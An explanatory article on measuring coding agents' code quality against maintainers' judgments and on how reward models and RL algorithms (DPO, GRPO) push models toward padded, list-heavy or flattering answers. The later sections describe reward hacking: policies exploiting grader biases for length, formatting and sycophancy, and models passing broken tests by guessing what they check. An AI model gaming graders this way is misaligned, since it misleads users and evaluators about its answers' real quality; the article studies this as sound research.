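In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands). Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents had tried to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. The benchmark counts an issue as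 solved if the change passes hidden tests. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and nobody told them who or what had written each change. They knew the changes had passed an automatic grader. They also had instructions to ignore missing tests, a fault that METR (2025) had counted against agents in an earlier, smaller study.

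Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To correct for this, the study divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. The average merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it after. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

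The correction is uncertain because it is based on 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if that rate were about 39%.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave one main reason:

- The change didn't solve the problem or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

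Better tests would have caught some of these faults, so the gap isn't only about taste. The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers rejected more of its code for quality.

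The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the large gap for pytest may come from one strict person. The gap remained about as large when METR counted as mergeable any change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way there, so the maintainers weren't just objecting to minor flaws.

The comparison with people is unfair to the agents, which had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get feedback and revise. The 47 human changes were the versions that projects had finally accepted. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Merge rates also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and depended on which models the analysis included.

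### Newer agents and real merges

Nobody appears to have repeated this study with agents from 2026. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped define what makes a change mergeable for the first version, and each task took about 40 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each criterion has a weight, and a change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker gets zero. The final score is the average of five runs.

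In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. These scores combine how often a model passes the blockers with how many of the criteria it meets when it does, so they are not merge rates. A model could score 45% by passing the blockers half the time and then meeting 90% of the criteria, or by always passing them and meeting 45%. To compare the scores with the METR results, we would need to know how human-written changes score on the same criteria.

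Merge rates on GitHub are often higher. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merge 84.3% of pull requests by Claude, 73.5% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those by Devin. But users choose which work to submit, can ask the agent to revise it, and may be merging it into their own projects. The agents may also get different tasks, so these figures don't rank them by code quality.

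A merge doesn't prove that code is good either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents wrote to fix performance problems. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, but nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had worked.

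### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose someone asks for a function that counts even numbers, and the hidden tests try to import a helper called `is_even` that the request never mentioned. All three versions of `count_even` would fail, although each does what the person asked.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The closer review covered only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may also contain faults.

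The benchmark had four main problems. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions omitted requirements that the tests enforced, and other descriptions were misleading. These three problems can make a good agent fail. The fourth, tests that barely check the requested feature, lets incomplete work pass. The engineers chose it as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the researchers and agents.

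The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are weak or because the models guess what the tests check.

Strict tests could have distorted the maintainer study too, since it counts every change that failed the tests as a rejection. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 such changes covering 27 issues. They found a valid change for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, but correcting for the error hardly affected the results.

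### Asking developers about readability

A merge decision doesn't show what a reviewer thought of the names, the structure or the comments. For Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, developers rated these separately by responding to 14 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements fall into three groups:

- Structure, such as whether names explain their purpose and whether the code is free of unnecessary operations.
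- Comments and explanations, such as whether comments appear where they help.
- Ease of use, meaning how easy the functions would be to use, change and test.

Three models from 2025 each built a program that works out an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Ten developers rated one program from each model, then said which they would choose if they had to work on one.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
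|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Code smells found by SonarQube | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| SonarQube maintainability grade | A | A | A |
| Developers who would choose it | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The most popular program passed the fewest tests and had the most code smells. Szych and Schwerk suggest that developers may prefer less correct code if it has a better structure, but a six-to-four split among ten people could easily be chance. The fact that none of them picked GPT-4.1's program is better evidence, because there would be less than a 2% chance of that if they had chosen at random.

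The developers criticised its code comments most, and some complained about a chaotic structure and about fixed values that users should have been able to configure. Their free-text responses were useful here because none of the 14 statements covers configuration. SonarQube gave this program the same top grade as the others. The developers also disagreed strongly about whether DeepSeek's program was overengineered, which an average score would hide.

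### How a model reviews code

A model judge can review code too. It usually gets the request and either the code or a patch that lists the added and removed lines. It may also get a reference solution, test results or access to the whole project. These inputs limit what it can detect. For example, a judge that can search the project might find an existing function like `count_where`, which a judge given only the patch would miss.

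*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 42 studies of model judges in software engineering. The judging criteria include how well the code works and handles errors, as well as its readability, efficiency, consistent style and freedom from redundant code. Some systems use a different judge for each criterion. Others give one judge a list of common programming mistakes, or have it translate the code into pseudocode first so that it can focus on the logic.

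As with essays, a judge can score two patches separately or compare them directly, once in each order. Given the two-line and padded versions of `count_even`, a useful judge would point out the redundant code. A preference for the version with more comments would be a warning sign.

Tools help a judge decide whether code works, but running a program doesn't show whether it is readable. In one experiment in the survey, letting a judge run the code raised its agreement with the correct answers from below 42% to about 72%.

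There is much less evidence on how well model judges agree with people about quality. Of the 27 studies of generated code that He and colleagues cover, about 20 list correctness as a criterion and only four list readability. The survey's highest correlation with human scores, 0.81, is for code translated between programming languages, where the main question is whether both versions do the same thing. Szych and Schwerk point out that a study suggesting models could replace human evaluators on some software tasks had only two human evaluators. In Kadam's comparison of coding techniques, a model judge showed a consistent preference that didn't clearly appear in human ratings.

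As with other expert verdicts, a model's agreement with one maintainer means little unless a second maintainer reviews the same patches. The projects' original reviewers approved all 47 of the human changes in the METR study, but the study's maintainers approved only 68% of them. A model that agreed with the original reviewers on every change would therefore match the study's maintainers only 68% of the time.

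### Extending a program step by step

Someone who reads code once has to guess which changes will come later, and making a change tests that guess. One problem in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts with a tool that searches Python files. The second step adds two more languages, and the fifth adds another three. At the first step, a program written only for Python may look better than one designed for many languages, because it is shorter. Its weakness appears only when the agent has to add the other languages.

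The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The researchers track two measures of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where each function counts as

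complexity × √(source lines)

For example, a 64-line function with a complexity of 12 counts as 12 × 8 = 96. Four 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 count as 12 each. Erosion is 96 / (96 + 48), or 0.67. Splitting the large function into three smaller ones would bring erosion to zero, whether or not that made the program easier to understand.

The researchers tested 15 models and compared their code with 473 open-source Python projects.

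| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the model wrote nearly identical branches for seven options. The agents' growth rates are only roughly comparable with the human ones, because each agent step adds a feature, while the human figures come from randomly sampled commits with varying amounts of work between them.

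No agent passed every test on any problem, though the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps. A prompt that warned against verbose and overengineered code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the model then passed all the tests at only 9.2% of steps. The real drop may be smaller, because the 14.8% came from the model's best run without the prompt. Still, code that was cleaner by these measures wasn't easier for the agent to extend correctly.

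*SlopCodeBench* can't show whether bad design causes later failures, because later steps may be harder and earlier mistakes carry over. To separate these causes, researchers have given an agent the same task on two versions of a program.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. The agent then tried to solve another issue, once starting from its own code and once from the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, its success rate was 1 to 13 percentage points lower when it started from its own code.

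Whether the agent's starting version handled invalid input or errors differently from the human version helped predict which one would cause trouble. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the human version reported an error. Differences in complexity or length didn't predict trouble. The differences in handling reflect gaps in the tests as much as flaws in design, and they explain only part of the result, since a model judge traced about 21% of the failures it examined to them.

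*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Over 1,996 comparisons, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

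Most of this came from earlier failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed tests for a previous change, and agents almost never fixed those failures. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, agents solved the new task only 1.4 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code (95% confidence interval from 4.0 points less to 1.1 points more). Pan and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from failing tests rather than from code that is hard to maintain.

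This result may be consistent with that of Patel and colleagues, whose agents did worse even though their earlier code had passed its tests. The interval allows a disadvantage of up to four points, and several of the gaps they found were about three. The changes were also small. Developers typically altered 17 lines in one file, so a poor design had little chance to cause trouble.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a newer benchmark, has 61 tasks in five programming languages. It gives models the requirements all at once, one at a time, or one at a time with corrections, so it could show how much worse agents do when they don't know later requirements in advance.

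Changing code later tests its design better than reading it once, but the result depends on which changes the researchers choose. If nobody ever needs the search tool to support a second language, a general design for many languages is as wasteful as the extra classes in `count_even`. Testing several plausible changes would be fairer than testing one. In both paired studies, agents made all the later changes, so the results don't show which code a person would find easier to extend.

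### Is elegance more than ease of change?

Programmers often call good code elegant, by which they may just mean that it will be easy to change. Clear names help the next programmer find the right line, and if no code is duplicated, they only have to fix a mistake once. If everyone found two versions equally easy to understand and change, a preference for one of them would be habit or fashion, and a grader could ignore it.

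Others would say that elegant code expresses an idea directly, and that this has value even if nobody changes the code. For example, a function can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, which takes n steps, or with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives the answer at once. Many programmers would call the formula more elegant, but it is harder to change. If the next request is to add up the squares, a programmer can adapt the loop with one small edit but has to replace the formula with a different one.

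A maintainer who expects new requirements has good reason to prefer the loop. Someone who equates elegance with ease of change could add that the formula's real advantage is speed, which is easy to measure separately, but this doesn't explain why people admire the formula even when speed is irrelevant.

The distinction rarely matters for everyday grading, because the verbose code and broken conventions that maintainers in the METR study objected to also make later work harder for people. It could matter more if agents take over most maintenance. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and found that none clearly predicted when those changes would make the next agent fail, although the study had only 36 such failures. If agents can easily extend tangled code, that code will do well on benchmarks where agents make the later changes,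 even if the people who must approve those changes can't follow it.

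## Why training rewards favour longer answers

If a grader overrates padding during training, the model learns to pad, whereas the same mistake on a benchmark may put the wrong model ahead. The preference for padding can come from the people or models that compare answers, the reward model trained on their choices, or the algorithm that adjusts the policy.

### Why raters choose longer answers

In most collections of preference data, the winning answers are longer on average. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted the words in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the losing answers' 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday requests, the winners were 36% longer. The two collections contain different answers,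 so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do. In a third collection, which averaged GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, the winners were only 13% longer.

Part of this preference is reasonable, because longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. They had GPT-4 answer requests under various instructions and then compare each answer with its normal one.

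| Version | Result against the normal answer |
|---|---|
| Detailed, covering all relevant aspects | Won more often |
| Concise, with only the crucial points | Lost more often |
| The normal answer pasted three times | Lost more often |
| Long, with broad and unrelated details | Lost more often |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the judge preferred longer answers mainly because those answers carry more information. They measure information by how hard the text is to predict from the request.

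But their padded versions were easy to spot, whereas most padding is relevant and doesn't repeat itself word for word, like the 300-word rice answer's sentences on why each step matters for food safety. More information is also not always more useful. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to be richly detailed, relevant and logical, its win rate against its own normal answers on AlpacaEval rose from 50% to 70%. The judge was GPT-4 again, so this doesn't show that the people asking wanted the extra detail.

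Raters may also treat length as a sign of thoroughness, especially when checking the facts takes much longer than glancing at the two answers. A rubric that gives a point for every topic covered also encourages longer answers.

### How the reward model learns a shortcut

A reward model learns from thousands of verdicts to predict which answers raters will prefer, and length is one of the easiest patterns for it to pick up. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe this as a shortcut. The reward model predicts that people will prefer longer answers, and the language model trained on its scores then writes more without adding more helpful information.

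Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.3 points for every 100 tokens. It compares two rice answers that it considers equally good, except that one has 200 extra tokens of padding, or about 150 words. The padded answer scores 0.6 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(padded answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.65

Without the length bonus, each answer would win 50% of the time. Padding can also hide a real fault. An answer that would win only 35% of comparisons on quality alone would win 50% if it were 200 tokens longer.

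In the classic study of this problem, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of replies from a model told to write one better and one worse. They fitted a reward model to each set and then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

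| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
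| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, people only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only about 2% of the gain remained within the bands. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained.

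For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave full marks for a target length and less for anything shorter or longer. The formula did about as well as the reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may have favoured longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model led the length-trained model to add description rather than repeat itself, because repetition would have moved it further away. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

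A slight preference for longer answers in the data can become a strong one after training because a weak but simple pattern can dominate the scores when quality is hard to learn. The reward models learned little from most of the examples, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. On WebGPT, the trained reward model matched the human preference 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

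Balancing the data by length helped in one case. The researchers removed examples from Stack until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the standard version's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62, so the reward model must have learned length-related patterns that the balancing didn't remove.

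### Flattery, lists and vague claims

Reward models have improved since 2023, but their scores still favour some features that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions in each pair were the model's rewrites. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

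The middle column shows what such rewrites could do to the rice answer.

| Feature | Example | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "It is generally advisable to allow the rice to cool in a timely manner before freezing." | Models chose the longer version 60% of the time |
| Structure | "1) Cool the rice. 2) Bag it. 3) Freeze it." | Models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed |
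| Jargon | "Rapid cooling inhibits the germination of bacterial endospores." | Reward models contradicted most people on over half of the pairs |
| Sycophancy | "What a thoughtful question! You're right to care about food safety." | Prompted judges chose flattery 75% to 85% of the time, people about 50% |
| Vagueness | "Careful handling helps to keep rice safe and tasty." | Reward models contradicted most people on over half of the pairs |

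Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that is noise, because a majority of three can easily change if someone else is asked. The direction of the errors is better evidence. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward model's (+0.36).

The 60% result for length is hard to interpret because it mixes a preference for padding with a preference for detail. The paper's example starts with a sentence about how regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol. It is worse prose, but it contains more information.

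Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Experts may use more technical terms and also give better answers, so raters may have chosen those answers without liking the jargon. A reward model trained only on raters' choices can't easily separate jargon from quality. Retraining on examples that break the link between these features and raters' choices reduced some of the errors but left most of the length problem.

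A surprisingly small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in format, with the formatted version marked as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format.

| Share of biased pairs added | Chose the version with a list | Chose the version with bold text |
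|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These were unusually easy to learn from, because the winner and loser differed only in format. The same number of formatted winners would probably have less effect in ordinary data, but ordinary data contains a far higher share than 0.7%. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons, 39% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 32% of losing ones.

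### How the optimiser amplifies a small bonus

Training adjusts the policy using only the reward model's scores, so it favours the changes that raise those scores most easily. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding bold text or a list is much easier than improving the content, and the same is true of adding a paragraph.

How far training shifts the policy toward longer answers depends on β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes the padded rice answer half the time, and the reward model scores it 0.6 points higher than the short one. Under the formula for the ideal end point of training, the trained policy writes the padded answer 77% of the time when β is 0.5, and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.1. With the lower β, a reward model that gives the padded answer a 65% chance of winning a comparison can thus produce a policy that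 almost never writes the short one.

Zhang and colleagues saw this amplification when they used their reward models for training. Lists and bold text became more common even with the reward model that had received no biased pairs. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers and getting them scored during training than when it learned once from a fixed set. A policy that keeps writing new answers has more chances to find the kinds that the reward model scores highly.

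### Summed probabilities in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, and the policy's own probabilities serve as the score:

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

As in the Bradley-Terry model, training reduces a penalty that depends on the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and a longer answer has more terms in that sum.

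Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token in the winning answer by 0.02, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The losing answer's score stays at zero.

| Length of the winner | Its score | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 55% |
| 400 tokens | 0.1 × 400 × 0.02 = 0.8 | 69% |

If the winner is four times as long, the same small change per token moves it four times as far. A long loser is just as easy to push down, so this doesn't favour long answers by itself. But if the winners in the data are usually longer, the easiest way for the model to reduce the penalty is to shift slightly towards the habits of long answers in general.

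The effect is clearest when the long answer repeats the short one and then continues. Suppose two answers about rice are identical except that one ends with a summary, and the rater prefers that one. The scores of the shared tokens cancel out, so the answers differ only in whether they stop or continue after those tokens, and training teaches the policy to continue.

Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, with and without DPO to see how much of DPO's benefit was due to length. The DPO versions did better even against reference answers of similar length, but their advantage was larger when the lengths weren't matched. GPT-4 judged the answers, so it isn't clear how much of either gain readers would have noticed.

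### Dividing by length in GRPO

Another popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can favour long answers even when the grader is perfect. It compares a group of answers to the same request, reinforces those that score above the group's average and penalises those below it. The original version then divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that this gives a long bad answer a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one.

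Suppose a group of four answers to a maths problem contains two right answers of 250 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 400 tokens. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the advantages are +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | Advantage | GRPO, per token | DAPO, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −1 / (4 × 100) = −0.0025 | −1 / 1,000 = −0.001 |
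| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −1 / (4 × 400) = −0.0006 | −1 / 1,000 = −0.001 |
| Right, 250 tokens each | +1 | 1 / (4 × 250) = 0.001 | 1 / 1,000 = 0.001 |

GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is four times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a quarter of the penalty, so training discourages it less. Among right answers, shorter ones get more encouragement per token. A policy trained this way should learn to write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

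The last column shows a later variant called DAPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, here 1,000, so all tokens count equally. Another variant drops the division by each answer's length, which *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes as reducing the bias. Several open-source versions of PPO had the same flaw as GRPO because they also divided by length.

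The measured effects are small. In *R²PO* (2026), early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers to school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. That test used only 100 problems, and wrong answers were already longer before training, perhaps because harder problems need more working. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers better evidence that the penalties matter, since a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers.

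*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly balance in GRPO. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right answers dominate each update, and the bias from dividing by length makes answers shorter. So dividing by length can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the algorithm and on how often the model answers correctly.

These experiments mostly measure reasoning on maths problems. In open-ended training, a "wrong" answer is one that scores below the group's average, and the same arithmetic applies. GRPO's length bias is much easier to fix than a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores. It is also probably a smaller cause of padded chat answers, because GRPO pushes the better answers to be shorter.

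### Over-optimisation

A grader that favours length can still be useful at first. Very short answers often leave out something important, so training a policy to write more will also make its answers more useful to readers for a while.

Suppose the first 100 tokens of an answer are worth 4 points to a reader, the next 100 are worth 2, the third 100 are worth 1, and everything after that is padding. The effort of reading subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens. The grader scores the content correctly but adds a point for every 100 tokens instead of subtracting one. In the sketch, Q is the true quality and G is the grader's score, shifted down by 2 points so that both curves start at the asterisk.

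```
Points
11 |                                 G
10 |                           G
 9 |                     G
 8 |               G
 7 |
 6 |         G
 5 |
 4 |         Q     Q
 3 |   *                 Q
 2 |                           Q
 1 |                                 Q
   +------------------------------------
      100   200   300   400   500   600
               Length in tokens
```

Training makes the model's answers longer because the grader's score always rises with length. Quality improves up to 200 tokens and stays level until 300, where over-optimisation begins and quality starts to fall. At 400 tokens, the grader's score has tripled, but the reader is no better off than at the start.

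A developer who sees only the grader's scores can't tell where quality peaks. That requires a better grader, such as a panel of readers who check samples during training. A stronger penalty for straying from the starting model slows the model's change but doesn't alter its direction.

Real graders make many errors besides favouring length. Over-optimisation also appeared when Ye and Benton trained models on their own grades. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising too hard for a reward model's score produced pathological summaries, and another study in which people's preference for a model's answers dropped once the reward passed a certain point.

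### Has training on verifiable tasks made prose worse?

Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code, and some people suspect that this has damaged the models' writing. Clark and colleagues suggested this training as a possible cause of the hard-to-read constructions they counted in AI prose. The training would explain overly compressed text better than padded text.

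According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-5.2's writing had declined. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, explaining that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. This doesn't show that the training itself harmed the writing, which could have suffered simply because the company spent less time on it. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* similarly argues that no developer in the industry is willing to give up mathematical or coding ability for slightly better prose, because there is little money in writing.

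A controlled experiment had mixed results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained as a chatbot. Each stage of training used 5,000 requests and the same algorithm. Some copies learned from maths problems with checked answers, some from chat requests scored by a reward model, and some from both in turn. The researchers then tested the copies on two sets of open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

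| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths only | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat only | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Chat, then maths | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Maths, then chat | 48.8% | 80.3% |

Training on maths alone made the model much better at open-ended requests, though it helped far less than training on chat. This fits the claim in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) that the benefits of verifiable training carry over to tasks such as outlining essays, but only to a limited extent. However, the starting model could barely hold a conversation, so almost any sensible training might have helped it.

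The fourth row is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Maths training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score by nine points, too much to be explained by the choice of test requests. But the Arena-Hard score didn't fall, and the AlpacaEval score was even lower when the maths came first. When the second stage used checked questions from many subjects instead of maths, the AlpacaEval score dropped by less than a point. The larger drop may be specific to maths problems or to this training run. The judge was a language model, and neither benchmark measures whether prose is a pleasure to read.

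Yin and colleagues also found that the models trained with the reward model wrote longer AlpacaEval answers as their training requests became more open-ended. These models still outperformed the maths-trained model on Arena-Hard when scores were adjusted for length and formatting, so they had learned to do more than pad their answers.

In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how a model's fiction changed at each stage of training. They gave four saved versions of the open model OLMo 32B the beginnings of 3,023 New Yorker stories and compared the continuations with the published ones. The base version had only learned to predict text. The next had also learned to imitate example answers, the third had gone through DPO, and the last had trained on verifiable tasks.

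| | Human | Base | Imitation | DPO | Verifiable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts within a story | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

A low value in the first row means the distance from one sentence to the next stays about the same, whereas the published stories mix small steps with sudden jumps. Li and colleagues say this flattening grows with each training stage, but their numbers show almost no change in the last stage. Nearly all of it happened during imitation and DPO, which teach a model to answer the way people are supposed to like.

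This is the best evidence against the hypothesis, though it comes from one family of models. The study didn't ask readers what they thought of the stories, and flat fiction is a different fault from compressed or padded explanations. OLMo's training on verifiable tasks may also have been small compared with the training leading developers do now.

Overall, a lack of writing training seems to explain the decline in prose better than direct damage from training on verifiable tasks. To test this, a developer could save a large model just before it trains on verifiable tasks, then train one copy only on those tasks and another on both those tasks and writing. Readers would compare the prose of both copies with that of the saved model. If only the first copy's prose got worse, the cause would be the lack of writing training, which the developer could add without giving up the training on maths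 and code.

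## Correcting evaluation scores for length

The AlpacaEval figures for the maths-trained and chat-trained models were length-controlled win rates. On the uncorrected benchmark, a model can raise its score just by writing more. Evaluators can correct the scores statistically, design a test in which padding doesn't help, or measure how much a reader learns per word of an answer.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

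AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed baseline, which was GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version. Both models answer the same 805 requests, and a model judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to these probabilities to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

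The regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap between the two scores split into three terms:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + L + I)))

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model | θm − θb | How much the judge prefers the tested model to the baseline, apart from length |
| L, the length | φ × tanh((length of model's answer − length of baseline's) / s) | The bonus for a longer answer |
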